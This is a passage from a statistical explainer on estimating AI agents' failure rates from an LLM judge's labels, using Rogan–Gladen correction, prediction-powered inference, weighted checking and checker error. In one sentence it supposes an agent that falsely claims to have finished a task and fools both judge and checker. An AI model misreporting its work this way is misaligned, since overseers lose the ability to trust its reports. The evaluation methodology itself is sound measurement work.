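translated here so that failure is positive. For the company's 500 checks, this means 60 failures and 440 non-failures. The interval would be ± 2.39 points, against ± 2.95 for an even split.

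The rule is derived for a nearly perfect judge, so it uses the label rate in place of the failure rate. When failures are rare, the label rate can be much too high. Minimising the variance directly gives a split of 29 failures and 471 non-failures, although the interval is hardly any narrower (± 2.36). The best split also depends on the agent's failure rate. At 40%, the same calculation would give about 305 failures and 195 non-failures, because misses would then matter more than false alarms.

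#### Checking runs directly

The company could instead have used its 500 expert checks on randomly chosen transcripts from the evaluation and estimated the failure rate from those alone, without the judge model. The interval would have been about ± 1.4 points, much narrower than the corrected one.

Lee and colleagues work out when using a judge reduces the human checking needed. They compare the corrected estimate, assuming the judge labels unlimited runs, with the failure rate humans would find by checking as many cases as were used to measure the judge's error rates. If the judge is equally good at recognising failures and non-failures, it must be right more than 85% of the time for the corrected estimate to ever be more precise. Such a judge that is right 90% of the time helps only if the true failure rate is between about 17% and 83%. For the company's agent, by the same formula, a judge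 with a sensitivity of 80% would need a false-positive rate below about 1.2% to help.

They estimated the error rates of seven judge models on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. None of the seven was good enough to beat direct checking, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Choi and colleagues similarly found that correction saved labels in only 6 of 56 pairs of models.

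The better reason for correcting is that a calibration set can be used again. Next month the company can evaluate a new agent with the same s and f and no new human review, provided the judge model makes mistakes at the same rates on the new agent's runs. If it does, comparisons between versions are also more precise than the separate intervals suggest. The false-positive rate drops out of the difference, as it does when label rates are compared:

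θ̂₁ − θ̂₂ = (p̂₁ − p̂₂)/Ĵ.

If 7.0% of 2,000 runs were labeled failures last month and 5.0% of 2,000 runs this month, the estimated improvement in the true failure rate is 2.6 percentage points, plus or minus 1.9. The company could be fairly confident that the agent had improved, even though it could not rule out a true failure rate close to zero.

### How well the method works in tests

Lee and colleagues ran simulations with a judge that catches 70% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of non-failures. They tried 21 true failure rates from 0% to 100%, with 1,000 labelled responses and 200 checked cases each time, and repeated every setting 10,000 times. Intervals calculated as if the labels were correct almost never contained the true rate, except at the few rates where missed failures and false flags nearly cancel. The Lang–Reiczigel intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every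 rate. This shows that the arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't test the assumption that the judge's error rates are constant, because the simulations assume it.

They also derived how large a calibration set must be for correction to reduce bias. The correction divides by an estimate of J, so it has a small bias of its own, which shrinks as the set grows. If the judge is right with probability q on both failures and non-failures, and the set has equal numbers of each, correction reduces the bias once the set has more than about 2q/(2q − 1)² cases. That is about 3 cases for q = 0.9, 30 for q = 0.6 and 110 for q = 0.55. The approximation behind this result is hardly reliable at 3 cases, and low bias is of little use if the estimate varies widely.

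A narrow interval takes far more checking. In one example, Lee and colleagues need about 200 checked cases to get an interval less than 10 percentage points wide with the judge from their simulations. But in that example the judge labels 70% of responses as failures, which equals its sensitivity, so the estimated failure rate is 100% and the upper half of the interval is cut off. If the same judge labelled half of the responses as failures, 200 checked cases would give an interval about 21 points wide, and narrowing it to 10 points would take nearly 900.

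Lee and colleagues tested the correction on real data from Chatbot Arena votes. They estimated how often people preferred each of six models' answers to an opponent's, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They randomly set aside 10% of the comparisons as a calibration set, estimated the win rate from the other 90%, and repeated this 100 times. The uncorrected win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits, depending on the model, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. That is too wide to separate the two best models, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, which had win rates of 85% and 79%.

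The effect on rankings was mixed. When other models were the judges, it was measured by how often the estimates put all six models in the right order.

| Judge | Share of comparisons checked | Right order, uncorrected | Right order, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

Applying one correction to all six models could not have changed their order, because a higher label rate would still mean a higher corrected rate. The order changed because each model had its own estimates of s and f. For the first two judges, correcting each model separately improved a distorted ranking. GPT-4.1's labels already ranked the models nearly correctly, and noisy estimates from small calibration sets made that ranking worse, but the result reversed with larger calibration sets.

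### When correction makes the estimate worse

Correction removes bias but adds variance, so it can raise the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. This happens when the uncorrected estimate has little bias or the calibration set is small.

If the company's true failure rate is 2.6%, correction reduces the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) from 2.45 to 1.26 percentage points. If the experts had checked fewer than about 83 non-failures, correction would have made the estimate less accurate. At a true rate of 13%, where the judge model's false alarms and misses cancel, correction raises the typical error from 0.75 to 1.5 points, even with all 500 checked cases.

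This is a weak argument for leaving the labels uncorrected, because the company can't tell from the label rate alone whether it is near the point where the errors cancel, and an uncorrected interval doesn't account for the remaining bias when they don't. It does give the company good reason to compare the likely bias with the standard error before deciding which figure to put first.

#### Estimates below zero

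The corrected rate is negative when the observed label rate is lower than the estimated false-positive rate, and above 100% when the label rate is higher than the estimated sensitivity. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator, describes such results as inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. The assumed rates may be wrong for the population, but chance alone often produces these results. If the company had checked only 100 non-failures, its estimate would have been negative about one time in eight, even if every assumption held.

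In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) asked four language models to recommend films, toys and local businesses, and counted a recommendation as a failure if the title was not in the catalogue. A judge model compared each title with eight similar catalogue entries. For films, the judge's labels gave failure rates of 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7% for the four models. After correction for the judge's measured error rates, three of the four rates were negative.

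Ravikumar attributes this to having only three checked film titles that were really missing from the catalogue. But those three titles determine only the sensitivity, which cannot make the estimate negative as long as J is positive. The reported figures imply that the false-positive rate is the cause. The other 40 checked film titles were in the catalogue, and the judge wrongly rejected one of them, so the measured false-positive rate is 2.5%, higher than three of the four label rates. With one error in 40, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 13%, so the film failures could all be false alarms.

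The toy catalogue did not have this problem. Failures were common there, and the checked titles included 41 failures and 37 non-failures. Correction changed the range of estimated failure rates across the four models from 49–61% to 44–65%.

Ravikumar kept the uncorrected rates as the main results. That is reasonable for comparing catalogues, because their rates differ by tens of percentage points. But the film rates are better treated as evidence that failures are rare than as measurements of how rare they are.

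The usual practice, which Flor and colleagues describe, is to replace a negative estimate with zero. This is sensible for a single published figure if the interval is reported with it, since zero alone could be read as a finding that the agent never fails. But if the company corrects the rate for each of 20 types of errand and then averages the results, this practice biases the average upward, because chance makes some estimates too low and others too high, and only the negative ones are adjusted.

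#### Judges that barely tell failures apart

Every term in the variance is divided by J², so halving J quadruples the variance if nothing else changes. If the judge model flagged 30% of failures and 20% of non-failures, J would be 0.10. With the same 2,000 runs and 500 checked cases, the interval for a true rate of 2.6% would then be about ± 42 percentage points.

Even that understates the problem, because the company would know J only to within about 0.10 either way. The estimated J could easily be close to zero or negative, where the delta method's approximation no longer holds. When s = f, the labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero, so the only remedy is a better adjudicator.

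### An application to AI peer reviewers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report their calibration in unusual detail in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They wanted to know how often two reviewers of the same scientific paper make the same criticism, and whether AI reviewers repeat each other more than people do. The reviews of 82 papers gave 65,704 pairs of criticisms, too many to compare by hand, so they used GPT-5.4 to label each pair as similar or not. "Positive" here means that two criticisms are similar rather than that something failed, but the mathematics is the same.

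In a check on 164 pairs, the judge correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs (87.1%) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (96.8%), which gives a false-positive rate of 3.2% and a Youden's J of 0.84. The Rogan–Gladen estimator can still be used even though similar pairs were much more common in this set than in the full data.

| Pairs of criticisms | Labelled similar | Corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
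| Two different people | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0.0–7.7% |
| A person and an AI reviewer | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3–9.0% |
| Two different AI reviewers | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2–25.4% |

Kim and colleagues computed the intervals with a cluster bootstrap because pairs from the same paper tend to resemble each other, while the ordinary variance formula assumes that pairs are independent. In each of 10,000 repetitions, they drew 82 papers at random from the original 82, allowing repeats, and recalculated the label rate from all the pairs in those papers. They also drew new values of the sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions based on the 70 and 94 checked pairs, then applied the correction, setting negative results to zero. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval, which includes uncertainty from both the papers and the judge's error rates.

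The first and last intervals are far apart, so the finding that AI reviewers overlap more than people do is secure, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Two AI reviewers agree about three and a half times as often as two people by the raw labels, and about six times as often after correction. The corrected ratio depends on three false alarms among 94 dissimilar pairs. It would have been about four with one false alarm and more than twenty with five.

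The calibration set also contained no pairs of criticisms by two people. Kim and colleagues assume that the judge's error rates are the same on those pairs, which they call plausible but untested. The assumption may not hold, because the two sets contain different kinds of dissimilar pairs. In 27 of the 94 dissimilar pairs in the calibration set, both criticisms concerned the same part of the paper but made different points about it. By the judge's labels, fewer than one in ten dissimilar pairs from two people are of that kind. If the judge is more likely to mislabel such pairs as similar, the 3.2% false-positive rate is too high for the human pairs. The correction would then subtract too much, and people would agree more often than 3.4% of the time.

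## Checking a sample of the runs

An evaluator who checks a random sample of the runs under evaluation can measure the labelling error in those runs directly, without relying on error rates measured on other data. Kim and colleagues' calibration set, for example, had no pairs of human criticisms, but a random sample of their 65,704 pairs would have included some.

Suppose the company draws 500 more tasks from the same pool and has the agent attempt them. The judge model labels these runs the same way it labelled the first 2,000, and experts then check all 500 without seeing the labels. They find 16 real failures. The judge model labelled 13 of these as failures and missed 3, and it also labelled 17 of the 484 non-failures as failures. So it labelled 6.0% of the checked runs as failures, while the experts found that 3.2% were. It labelled 5.0% of the 2,000 unchecked runs as failures.

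### Subtracting the average error

Let Y be a run's true status and Ŷ its label, each equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The labelling error, Ŷ − Y, is 1 for a false alarm, −1 for a missed failure and 0 for a correct label. Its average over all runs is p − θ, the bias of the label rate. The 500 checked runs contain 17 false alarms and 3 missed failures, so the estimated bias is (17 − 3)/500, or 2.8 percentage points. Subtracting this from the unchecked runs' label rate of 5.0% gives an estimated true failure rate of 2.2%.

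With n unchecked runs and m checked ones, the estimator is

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ Ŷ − (1/m) Σ (Ŷ − Y),

where the first sum runs over the unchecked runs and the second over the checked ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave this method its name, usually shortened to PPI. For an average such as a failure rate, they note, it is the difference estimator that survey statisticians already used. Their contribution was to extend the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, with predictions from any machine-learning system.

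The two averages come from different runs, so their variances add:

Var(θ̂) = p(1 − p)/n + Var(Ŷ − Y)/m.

The squared error is 1 for every wrong label and 0 for every correct one, so Var(Ŷ − Y) is the share of wrong labels minus the squared bias. With the true values used so far (θ = 2.6%, s = 0.80 and f = 0.03), the variance is 0.0344 − 0.0006 = 0.0338. The standard error is 0.96 percentage points, and the 95% margin is about ± 1.9 points. The other margins below use the same true values.

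### Why the random draw is enough

The expected value of the PPI estimate is p − (p − θ) = θ, whatever s and f are and even if they vary from run to run. For example, the judge model might miss most failures in long transcripts, or flag every run that mentions a refund. Because the company picks the checked runs at random, long transcripts and refunds are as common among them as among the unchecked runs, apart from chance, so the checks give an unbiased estimate of the judge's average error. By contrast, the Rogan–Gladen correction with archived runs requires the judge to have the same error rates in the archive as in the evaluation, which the company can't guarantee.

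If the experts skip the longest transcripts and replace them with shorter ones, the checked runs no longer represent the rest, which can spoil the estimate. The judge model also has to be fixed beforehand. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that validity depends on generating the predictions independently of the data used for inference. If engineers rewrite the judge's instructions until it agrees with the experts on these 500 runs, it will err less often on them than on the other 2,000, and the estimated bias will be wrong. Engineers should use other checked runs to revise the instructions.

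### How much weight the labels deserve

The 500 checks alone give a margin of ± 1.4 points. PPI uses the same checks plus 2,000 labels from the judge model, but its margin is wider, at ± 1.9 points. This is the original version of PPI, and inaccurate predictions can make its intervals worse than those from the checks alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) lists this as a limitation. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* says that poor predictions merely fail to improve efficiency, which understates the problem for this version.

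In the company's sample, the checked runs have a label rate of 6.0%, against 5.0% for the unchecked ones. This suggests that the checked sample happened to contain slightly too many failures, so it makes sense to lower the estimate from 3.2%. PPI lowers it by the full percentage point, which would be right only if each extra failure label corresponded to one extra failure. But only about 42% of runs with a failure label are failures, compared with about 0.5% of runs without one, so each extra label corresponds to an average of only about 0.41 extra failures.

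PPI++ therefore applies a fraction of the adjustment:

θ̂ = Ȳ + λ(p̂ − p̂c),

where Ȳ is the share of failures among the checked runs, p̂ the label rate of the unchecked runs and p̂c the label rate of the checked ones. With λ = 0 the labels play no part, and λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI. The two label rates have the same expected value, so any λ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. The variance is

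Var(θ̂) = [θ(1 − θ) − 2λ Cov(Y, Ŷ)]/m + λ²p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m),

and setting its derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight,

λ* = [n/(n + m)] × Cov(Y, Ŷ)/Var(Ŷ) = [n/(n + m)] × Jθ(1 − θ)/[p(1 − p)].

For the company, the first factor is 2,000/2,500 = 0.8, which allows for sampling error in the label rate among the unchecked runs. The second is 0.41. Their product is about 0.33, and the margin falls to ± 1.2 points. In practice, the company has to estimate λ from the same checks, which adds a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows.

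The Rogan–Gladen estimator turns out to belong to the same family when the calibration set is a random sample. Among the checked runs, the label rate is exactly p̂c = f̂ + ĴȲ. Replacing f̂ in (p̂ − f̂)/Ĵ by p̂c − ĴȲ gives

θ̂ = Ȳ + (p̂ − p̂c)/Ĵ,

which is the PPI++ formula with a weight of 1/Ĵ, or about 1.3.

| Estimator | Weight on the labels | Estimate from the company's sample | 95% margin, in points |
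|---|---|---|---|
| Checks alone | 0 | 3.2% | ± 1.4 |
| Tuned PPI | 0.33 | 2.9% | ± 1.2 |
| PPI | 1 | 2.2% | ± 1.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.3 | 1.9% | ± 2.4 |

The variance exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to (λ − λ*)², where λ* is the best weight. Ordinary PPI therefore has a lower variance than the checks alone only if λ* is above 1/2, and Rogan–Gladen does only if λ* is above 1/(2J), which is 0.65 here. When failures are rare, most failure labels tend to be false alarms and λ* is low.

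Rogan–Gladen does worst because it uses the checks only to estimate s and f. Its formula starts from Ȳ, the failure rate the experts found, but p̂c contains ĴȲ, so the final term cancels Ȳ. The estimate therefore leaves out the most direct evidence the company has about θ, which is that 16 of 500 randomly chosen runs failed. Leaving out the sample's failure rate was an advantage with the archive, because the company had decided how many failures that sample would contain.

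Tuning also protects against a bad judge. For the judge that flags 30% of failures and 20% of non-failures, the Rogan–Gladen margin was about ±42 points. Tuned PPI would give that judge's labels almost no weight, and its margin would stay at about ±1.4 points.

With only a dozen or so failures among the checked runs, a symmetric interval is rough. Chen and colleagues instead calculate the interval on the log-odds scale, log(θ/(1 − θ)), and convert the endpoints back. For an estimate of 2.6% and the tuned standard error, the interval is 1.6% to 4.1%.

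### The joint likelihood

The labels alone could not separate θ, s and f. The checked runs can, and maximum likelihood combines both kinds of data in a single fit. Each unchecked run contributes p or 1 − p to the likelihood, according to its label. Each checked run contributes the probability of its combination of status and label. For the company's data the log-likelihood is

100 log p + 1,900 log(1 − p) + 13 log(θs) + 3 log[θ(1 − s)] + 17 log[(1 − θ)f] + 467 log[(1 − θ)(1 − f)],

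with p = sθ + f(1 − θ) as before. The estimates are the values of θ, s and f that make this as large as possible.

Chen and colleagues suggest finding them numerically, but the sum has a simple solution if we describe the runs by label first and status second. Every one of the 2,500 labels helps to estimate the label rate, which is 130/2,500 or 5.2%. The checks show that 13 of 30 runs with a failure label were failures, and 3 of 470 without one. The estimated failure rate is therefore

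0.052 × 13/30 + 0.948 × 3/470 ≈ 2.9%.

Tuned PPI gives the same figure, and exactly the same if λ is estimated from the same checks. The design is essentially the one Tenenbein proposed in 1970, with a judge model as the cheap classification method. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also includes the judge's error rates in the likelihood, and one version lets the judge's performance vary across strata of the outputs.

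Chen and colleagues derive the same estimate from semiparametric theory, which gives the smallest variance a well-behaved estimator can have in large samples without assumptions about how labels relate to the truth. An estimator with that variance is called efficient. Here the efficient estimator replaces each label with the share of real failures among checked runs with that label, averages these values over all 2,500 runs, and adds the average remaining error on the checked runs. With yes-or-no labels, that average error is zero and the estimate is again 2.9%.

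The approaches differ when the judge gives scores, say from 1 to 5. PPI++ assumes that a single multiplier converts scores into outcomes, while the efficient estimator can estimate the average outcome for each score separately. In simulations with three-level scores and a continuous true outcome, Chen and colleagues found that all the corrected methods kept their stated coverage. The flexible efficient estimator had the narrowest intervals when the relation between score and outcome was not linear.

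### How the estimators perform

Chen and colleagues prove that the order in the table holds generally in large samples with randomly chosen checks. The efficient estimator, maximum likelihood and optimally tuned PPI have the same variance, ordinary PPI has a larger one, and Rogan–Gladen has the largest unless the judge is perfect. For an imperfect judge, the best weight is always below 1. Ordinary PPI uses a weight of 1 and Rogan–Gladen uses 1/J, which is above 1, so Rogan–Gladen is always further from the best weight and has the larger variance.

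Their simulations used 2,000 responses, of which humans checked about 20, 100 or 200. True rates ranged from 10% to 90%, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity from 0.6 to 0.8. The corrected methods' intervals generally achieved their stated coverage. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, tuned PPI and the efficient estimator typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than PPI's. When the judge was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from tuned PPI and the efficient estimator. Rogan–Gladen was also considerably biased when humans checked only 20 responses, because those 20 may include only a few cases of the rarer class, and the judge's error rate on that class has to be estimated from them.

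They then tried the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, comparing Claude Opus 4 with each of three other models. Each comparison had between 414 and 494 votes, and 10% of them served as checks. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, labelled everything. Over 1,000 random splits, the average widths of the 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were:

| Method | Average width, in percentage points |
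|---|---|
| Tuned PPI, efficient estimator, maximum likelihood | 27–30 |
| PPI | 35–44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 |

The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, which is unsurprising because they covered most of the possible values. In some comparisons, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true win rate.

These results are a good reason to prefer tuned PPI to Rogan–Gladen when the checks are random, but a weaker reason to use a judge at all. Each calibration set had 41 to 49 human votes, which alone would give 90% intervals about 24 to 26 points wide by the ordinary binomial formula. The judges had a J between 0.14 and 0.46, and at that level their labels seem to have added nothing useful.

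### Checks from a different population

Lee and colleagues accept that other methods can have lower variance than Rogan–Gladen, but their simulations showed that these methods are biased when the checked cases come from a population with a different failure rate. On the 500 runs in the company's archive, for example, the judge model made 20 misses and 12 false alarms, so its average error was (12 − 20)/500, or −1.6 points. Subtracting that from the label rate gives 5.0% + 1.6% = 6.6%, but the true rate is 2.6%. The correction raises the estimate when it should lower it, because the archive has so many failures that misses outnumber false alarms.

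Tuning makes the estimate worse. Tuned PPI starts from the 20% failure rate among the checked runs in the archive and ends at about 11%. Maximum likelihood also gives about 11%, while Rogan–Gladen gives 2.6%.

Lee and colleagues think such differences are common in practice. Human checks are expensive, so evaluators collect them in advance and keep them, while the runs to be evaluated arrive in batches whose failure rates vary. Chen and colleagues assume that the cases humans check are chosen by a random process, and leave shifts between the two sets to future work. Each group is right about the design it studies, and the company can tell which design it has by asking how the checked runs were chosen.

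Random checks on one agent can't be reused for the next. As Fiedler points out, PPI++ needs checked responses from the particular model under evaluation, so if the company evaluated a new agent every month, it would need another 500 expert checks each month. With Rogan–Gladen, the company could reuse the archive, but it would need new checks to find out whether the judge model's error rates had changed.

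### Why the labels are worth so little

With unlimited labels, tuned PPI has 1 − ρ² times the variance of an estimate from the checks alone, where ρ is the correlation between label and true status. Labels can therefore increase the effective number of checks by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²). For the company, ρ² is 0.32, so the maximum factor is 1.46. Its 500 checks and 2,000 labels give about the same precision as 670 checks alone, and adding more labels could raise that to at most about 730.

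Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased estimator using the same labels and randomly chosen checks has a lower variance than optimally tuned PPI. They also show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. In that case, using the labels helps at most as much as doubling the number of checks.

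The company meets the condition because its judge model is right about 96.6% of the time, which is less often than the agent succeeds (97.4%).

The condition has a simple meaning in terms of failures. If the judge is wrong at least as often as the agent fails, then

f(1 − θ) + (1 − s)θ ≥ θ, and so f(1 − θ) ≥ sθ.

False alarms are at least as common as correct failure labels, so precision, the share of runs labeled as failures that really failed, is at most one half. For yes-or-no labels, ρ² equals J times the difference between precision and the share of real failures among the other runs. That difference is therefore at most one half. J is at most 1, so if J is positive, ρ² is at most one half.

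So the limit applies to the company's judge model whenever the true failure rate is below about 3.6%, the rate at which half its failure labels would be right. Judges save the most human work on systems that fail often. For an agent that fails 40% of the time, the same judge model could make the human checks worth up to 2.7 times as many.

The rate at which a program agrees with people gives little idea of the saving. Dorner and colleagues show that for any agreement rate from 50% up to, but not including, 100%, there is a case in which the labels have no bias and are still worthless. One example is a program that flags 2.6% of the company's runs at random. It would label about 95% of runs correctly and get the failure rate right on average, but its labels would be unrelated to which runs failed. The company would not know that the bias was zero, so it would still have to estimate the bias,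 which would be as hard as estimating θ from the checks.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible factor on two benchmarks, the multiple-choice test MMLU and the chatbot test MT-Bench. It exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. They note that earlier studies using PPI to evaluate models rarely raised the effective number of checks by more than 50% and never doubled it. The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on the choice of models.

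A judge that makes only a fraction ε of the evaluated model's mistakes can raise the theorem's limit to 2/ε. Such a judge may be realistic where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A judge can also report a probability instead of a yes or no. When Llama 3.1 405B did this on MMLU, its labels became consistently more useful. The factor rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. The theorem also assumes that every run is equally likely to be checked. When failures are rare, the most helpful change is to drop this assumption and make some runs more likely to be checked than others.

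### Checking some runs more often than others

The judge model labelled 100 of the original 2,000 runs as failures. If the experts check a random 500 of the 2,000 runs, they will read about 25 of the flagged transcripts, which are about equally likely to be failures or successes, and about 475 of the others, nearly all of which are successes. They would learn more from reading all 100 flagged transcripts and a random 400 of the other 1,900.

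Suppose they do, and find 42 failures in the flagged group and 2 among the 400. Dividing 44 by 500 would give 8.8%, which is far too high because the experts deliberately read the most suspicious transcripts. The remedy is to weight each checked run by the inverse of its chance of being checked. The flagged runs were certain to be checked, so each counts once. The others had a chance of 400/1,900, so each stands for 4.75 runs. The estimate is

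(42 × 1 + 2 × 4.75)/2,000 ≈ 2.6%.

In general, if run i has a probability πᵢ of being checked,

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ Yᵢ/πᵢ,

where N is the number of runs and the sum covers those the experts checked. A failure enters the sum with probability πᵢ and then counts 1/πᵢ times, so on average it counts once. As with PPI, the argument makes no assumption about the judge model's errors.

The margin is about ± 0.9 points. Matching that with random checks alone would take about 1,130 runs, and checking all 2,000 would only reduce the margin to ± 0.7. Using the labels to choose which runs the experts check therefore more than doubles the value of the 500 checks, a gain that was impossible when every run was equally likely to be chosen.

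The company also couldn't do much better by dividing the 500 checks differently. The usual rule in survey sampling divides checks in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation within it. That would assign about 130 checks to the flagged runs, but there are only 100 flagged runs.

Chen and colleagues sketch a more general estimator, in which the chance of being checked can depend on the label and on anything else recorded about the run, such as the type of task. The estimator averages a predicted probability of failure over all runs, then adds the prediction errors from the checked runs, weighted by the inverse of each run's chance of being checked. *PPI++* points out that with equal chances of checking and the raw label as the prediction, this reduces to the PPI++ estimator with λ = n/(n + m). For the company's random sample, λ would be 0.8, well above the best value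 of 0.33, so inverse weighting does not make up for a poor prediction.

The company has to know each run's chance of being checked. The simplest way is to let a random-number generator choose the runs and record the chances it used. If an expert picks a transcript because it looks odd, its chance of being picked is unknown. Very small chances make the estimate sensitive to individual failures. If the experts had read only 40 of the 1,900 unflagged transcripts, each failure they found would stand for 47.5 runs and raise the estimated failure rate by 2.4 percentage points.

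Even with 400 checks, the estimate depends on a few cases. The 1,900 unflagged runs contain 10 real failures, and the experts have about a 9% chance of finding none of them. The estimate would then be 2.1%, and the usual variance formula would wrongly treat the unflagged runs as free of failures.

### Checking only the labelled failures

Reading the 400 unflagged transcripts lets the company account for failures that were never flagged. It takes a lot of an expert's time and finds only two failures, because almost every unflagged transcript is a success. If the company read only the 100 flagged transcripts, it would remove the 58 false alarms and report the 42 confirmed failures, a rate of 2.1% that leaves out every unflagged failure.

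Checking only the flagged runs removes the false alarms but none of the misses. Unflagged runs had no chance of being checked, so weighting can't correct for the failures among them. The reported rate estimates sθ = 0.80 × 2.6% ≈ 2.1%, however many runs the company adds.

Medical statisticians call the problem verification bias, which Begg and Greenes described in 1983 for diagnostic tests. Doctors are more likely to send patients for a definitive examination after a positive test, so a study limited to examined patients makes the test seem better at detecting the disease than it is. Begg and Greenes corrected for this by calculating the share of diseased patients separately for positive and negative results, which requires examining some patients who tested negative.

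If the experts are right, the confirmed failures still put a lower bound of 2.1% on the failure rate in these 2,000 runs. Allowing for chance in which runs the company got, the rate for the whole pool is probably at least 1.6%, the lower end of the Wilson interval. There is no useful upper bound, because the unread transcripts could contain a thousand more failures. Checking only the flagged runs can therefore show that an agent fails too often for some purpose, but not that it fails rarely enough.

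The same 100 checks can be combined with an outside estimate of sensitivity, s, to estimate the true failure rate, θ. The confirmed rate is sθ, so dividing it by s gives θ. With the archive's sensitivity estimate of 80%, θ is 2.1%/0.80 ≈ 2.6%, with a margin of about ±0.8 points. The Rogan–Gladen estimate from the same archive had a margin of ±2.5 points, mostly because the false-positive rate was uncertain. That rate no longer matters once the experts have removed the false alarms by hand.

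The narrow margin holds only if the judge model is as sensitive to the current agent's failures as it was to those in the archive. If it now catches only half of them, the true failure rate is about 4.2%, and even checking every flagged transcript would not reveal this.

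## How far a checked answer can be trusted

Experts who read long transcripts make mistakes too. Every correction so far has treated their verdicts as the truth, so those mistakes end up in the corrected failure rate.

### What faulty checks do to the estimate

Suppose the company's checkers catch every real failure but wrongly fail 2% of the runs that succeeded. If the true failure rate is 2.6%, they will call 2.6% + 0.02 × 97.4% ≈ 4.5% of runs failures. Now suppose they check a faultless judge model, which labels all the real failures as failures and nothing else. Its apparent sensitivity is

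0.026/(0.026 + 0.0195) ≈ 57%.

The other 43% of its supposed failures are successful runs that the checkers mislabeled. The judge model's label rate of 2.6% exactly matched the true failure rate, but if the company trusts the checks and divides that rate by 0.57, it will report 4.5%.

The same thing happens with any estimator that uses random checks, including PPI and maximum likelihood. Checkers also have a sensitivity and a false-positive rate, and these estimators converge on the rate at which checkers call runs failures. When failures are rare, the checkers' false alarms matter far more than their misses. Checkers who missed 10% of real failures and raised no false alarms would report a failure rate of 2.3%, close to the true rate.

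The company's archive offers some protection against checkers' false alarms. If 20% of the archived runs really failed and the checkers had a 2% false-alarm rate, a faultless judge would appear to catch 93% of failures, and the corrected failure rate for the current agent would be 2.8%.

Medical researchers evaluate a test by comparing its results with a reference standard, and errors in that standard can make a good test look bad. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) cites a hypothetical case in which a test with a true sensitivity of 98% appears to have a sensitivity of 67.1%. The bias is usually downward, but the paper shows that it can go either way, depending on which cases the reference gets wrong. For example, if an agent falsely claims to have finished a task and fools both the judge model and the checker, the run counts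 as a success that the judge labelled correctly, and the judge looks more accurate than it is.

If the company knew its checkers' error rates, it could correct the failure rate they found with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which gives (4.5% − 2%)/(1 − 0.02) ≈ 2.6%. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, identifies seven methods that adjust a test's sensitivity and specificity for known errors in the reference. To use any of them, someone must first measure the checkers' error rates.

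If the definition settles every case, checkers' average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. The AgentRewardBench annotators agreed 89.3% of the time, so their average error rate would be at least 5.4%, twice the company's failure rate. The people who labeled reasoning traces for safety in *Chain of Risk* agreed only 80.9% of the time, but they used a five-point scale, and some of their differences would disappear in a yes-or-no label. Neither agreement figure gives a maximum error rate, because checkers can agree by making the same mistake.

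### What makes a check independent

A checker who sees only what the judge model saw will tend to make the same mistakes. Ravikumar found an extreme case when testing a program that matched recommended titles against a catalogue. In the first round, the annotator chose among catalogue entries that the program had suggested. When the program missed a film that was in the catalogue, the annotator's list lacked it too, so the annotator agreed that the film was not there. On the catalogue where the program erred most, these labels made the program seem never to reject a title wrongly. Ravikumar discarded them and drew the second round's suggestions from a separate index. Part of that index ranked entries by the same kind of similarity that the matching programs used, so the second round was still not fully independent.

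The best checks use evidence that the judge model lacked. If the agent was asked to place an order, the checker can look for the order in the supplier's system instead of reading the agent's account. If it was asked to fix a program, the checker can run that program on inputs that the test suite leaves out. A checker who inspects the outcome is unlikely to be misled by the agent's summary.

Checkers also need the written definition of failure before they see any results. If each applies a different standard, the company will count some of the differences as the judge model's errors.

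#### Showing the checker the label

People who see a verdict before forming their own tend to move towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. Anchoring makes the judge model look more accurate than it is and leaves too much of its bias in the estimate. In the company's random sample, the estimated bias was 2.8 percentage points and the PPI estimate was 2.2%. If the checkers had seen the labels and accepted half of those they would otherwise have overruled, the estimated bias would have been 1.4 points and the PPI estimate 3.6%. If they had always deferred to the labels, they would have found no bias, and the PPI estimate would have equalled the judge model's uncorrected 5%.

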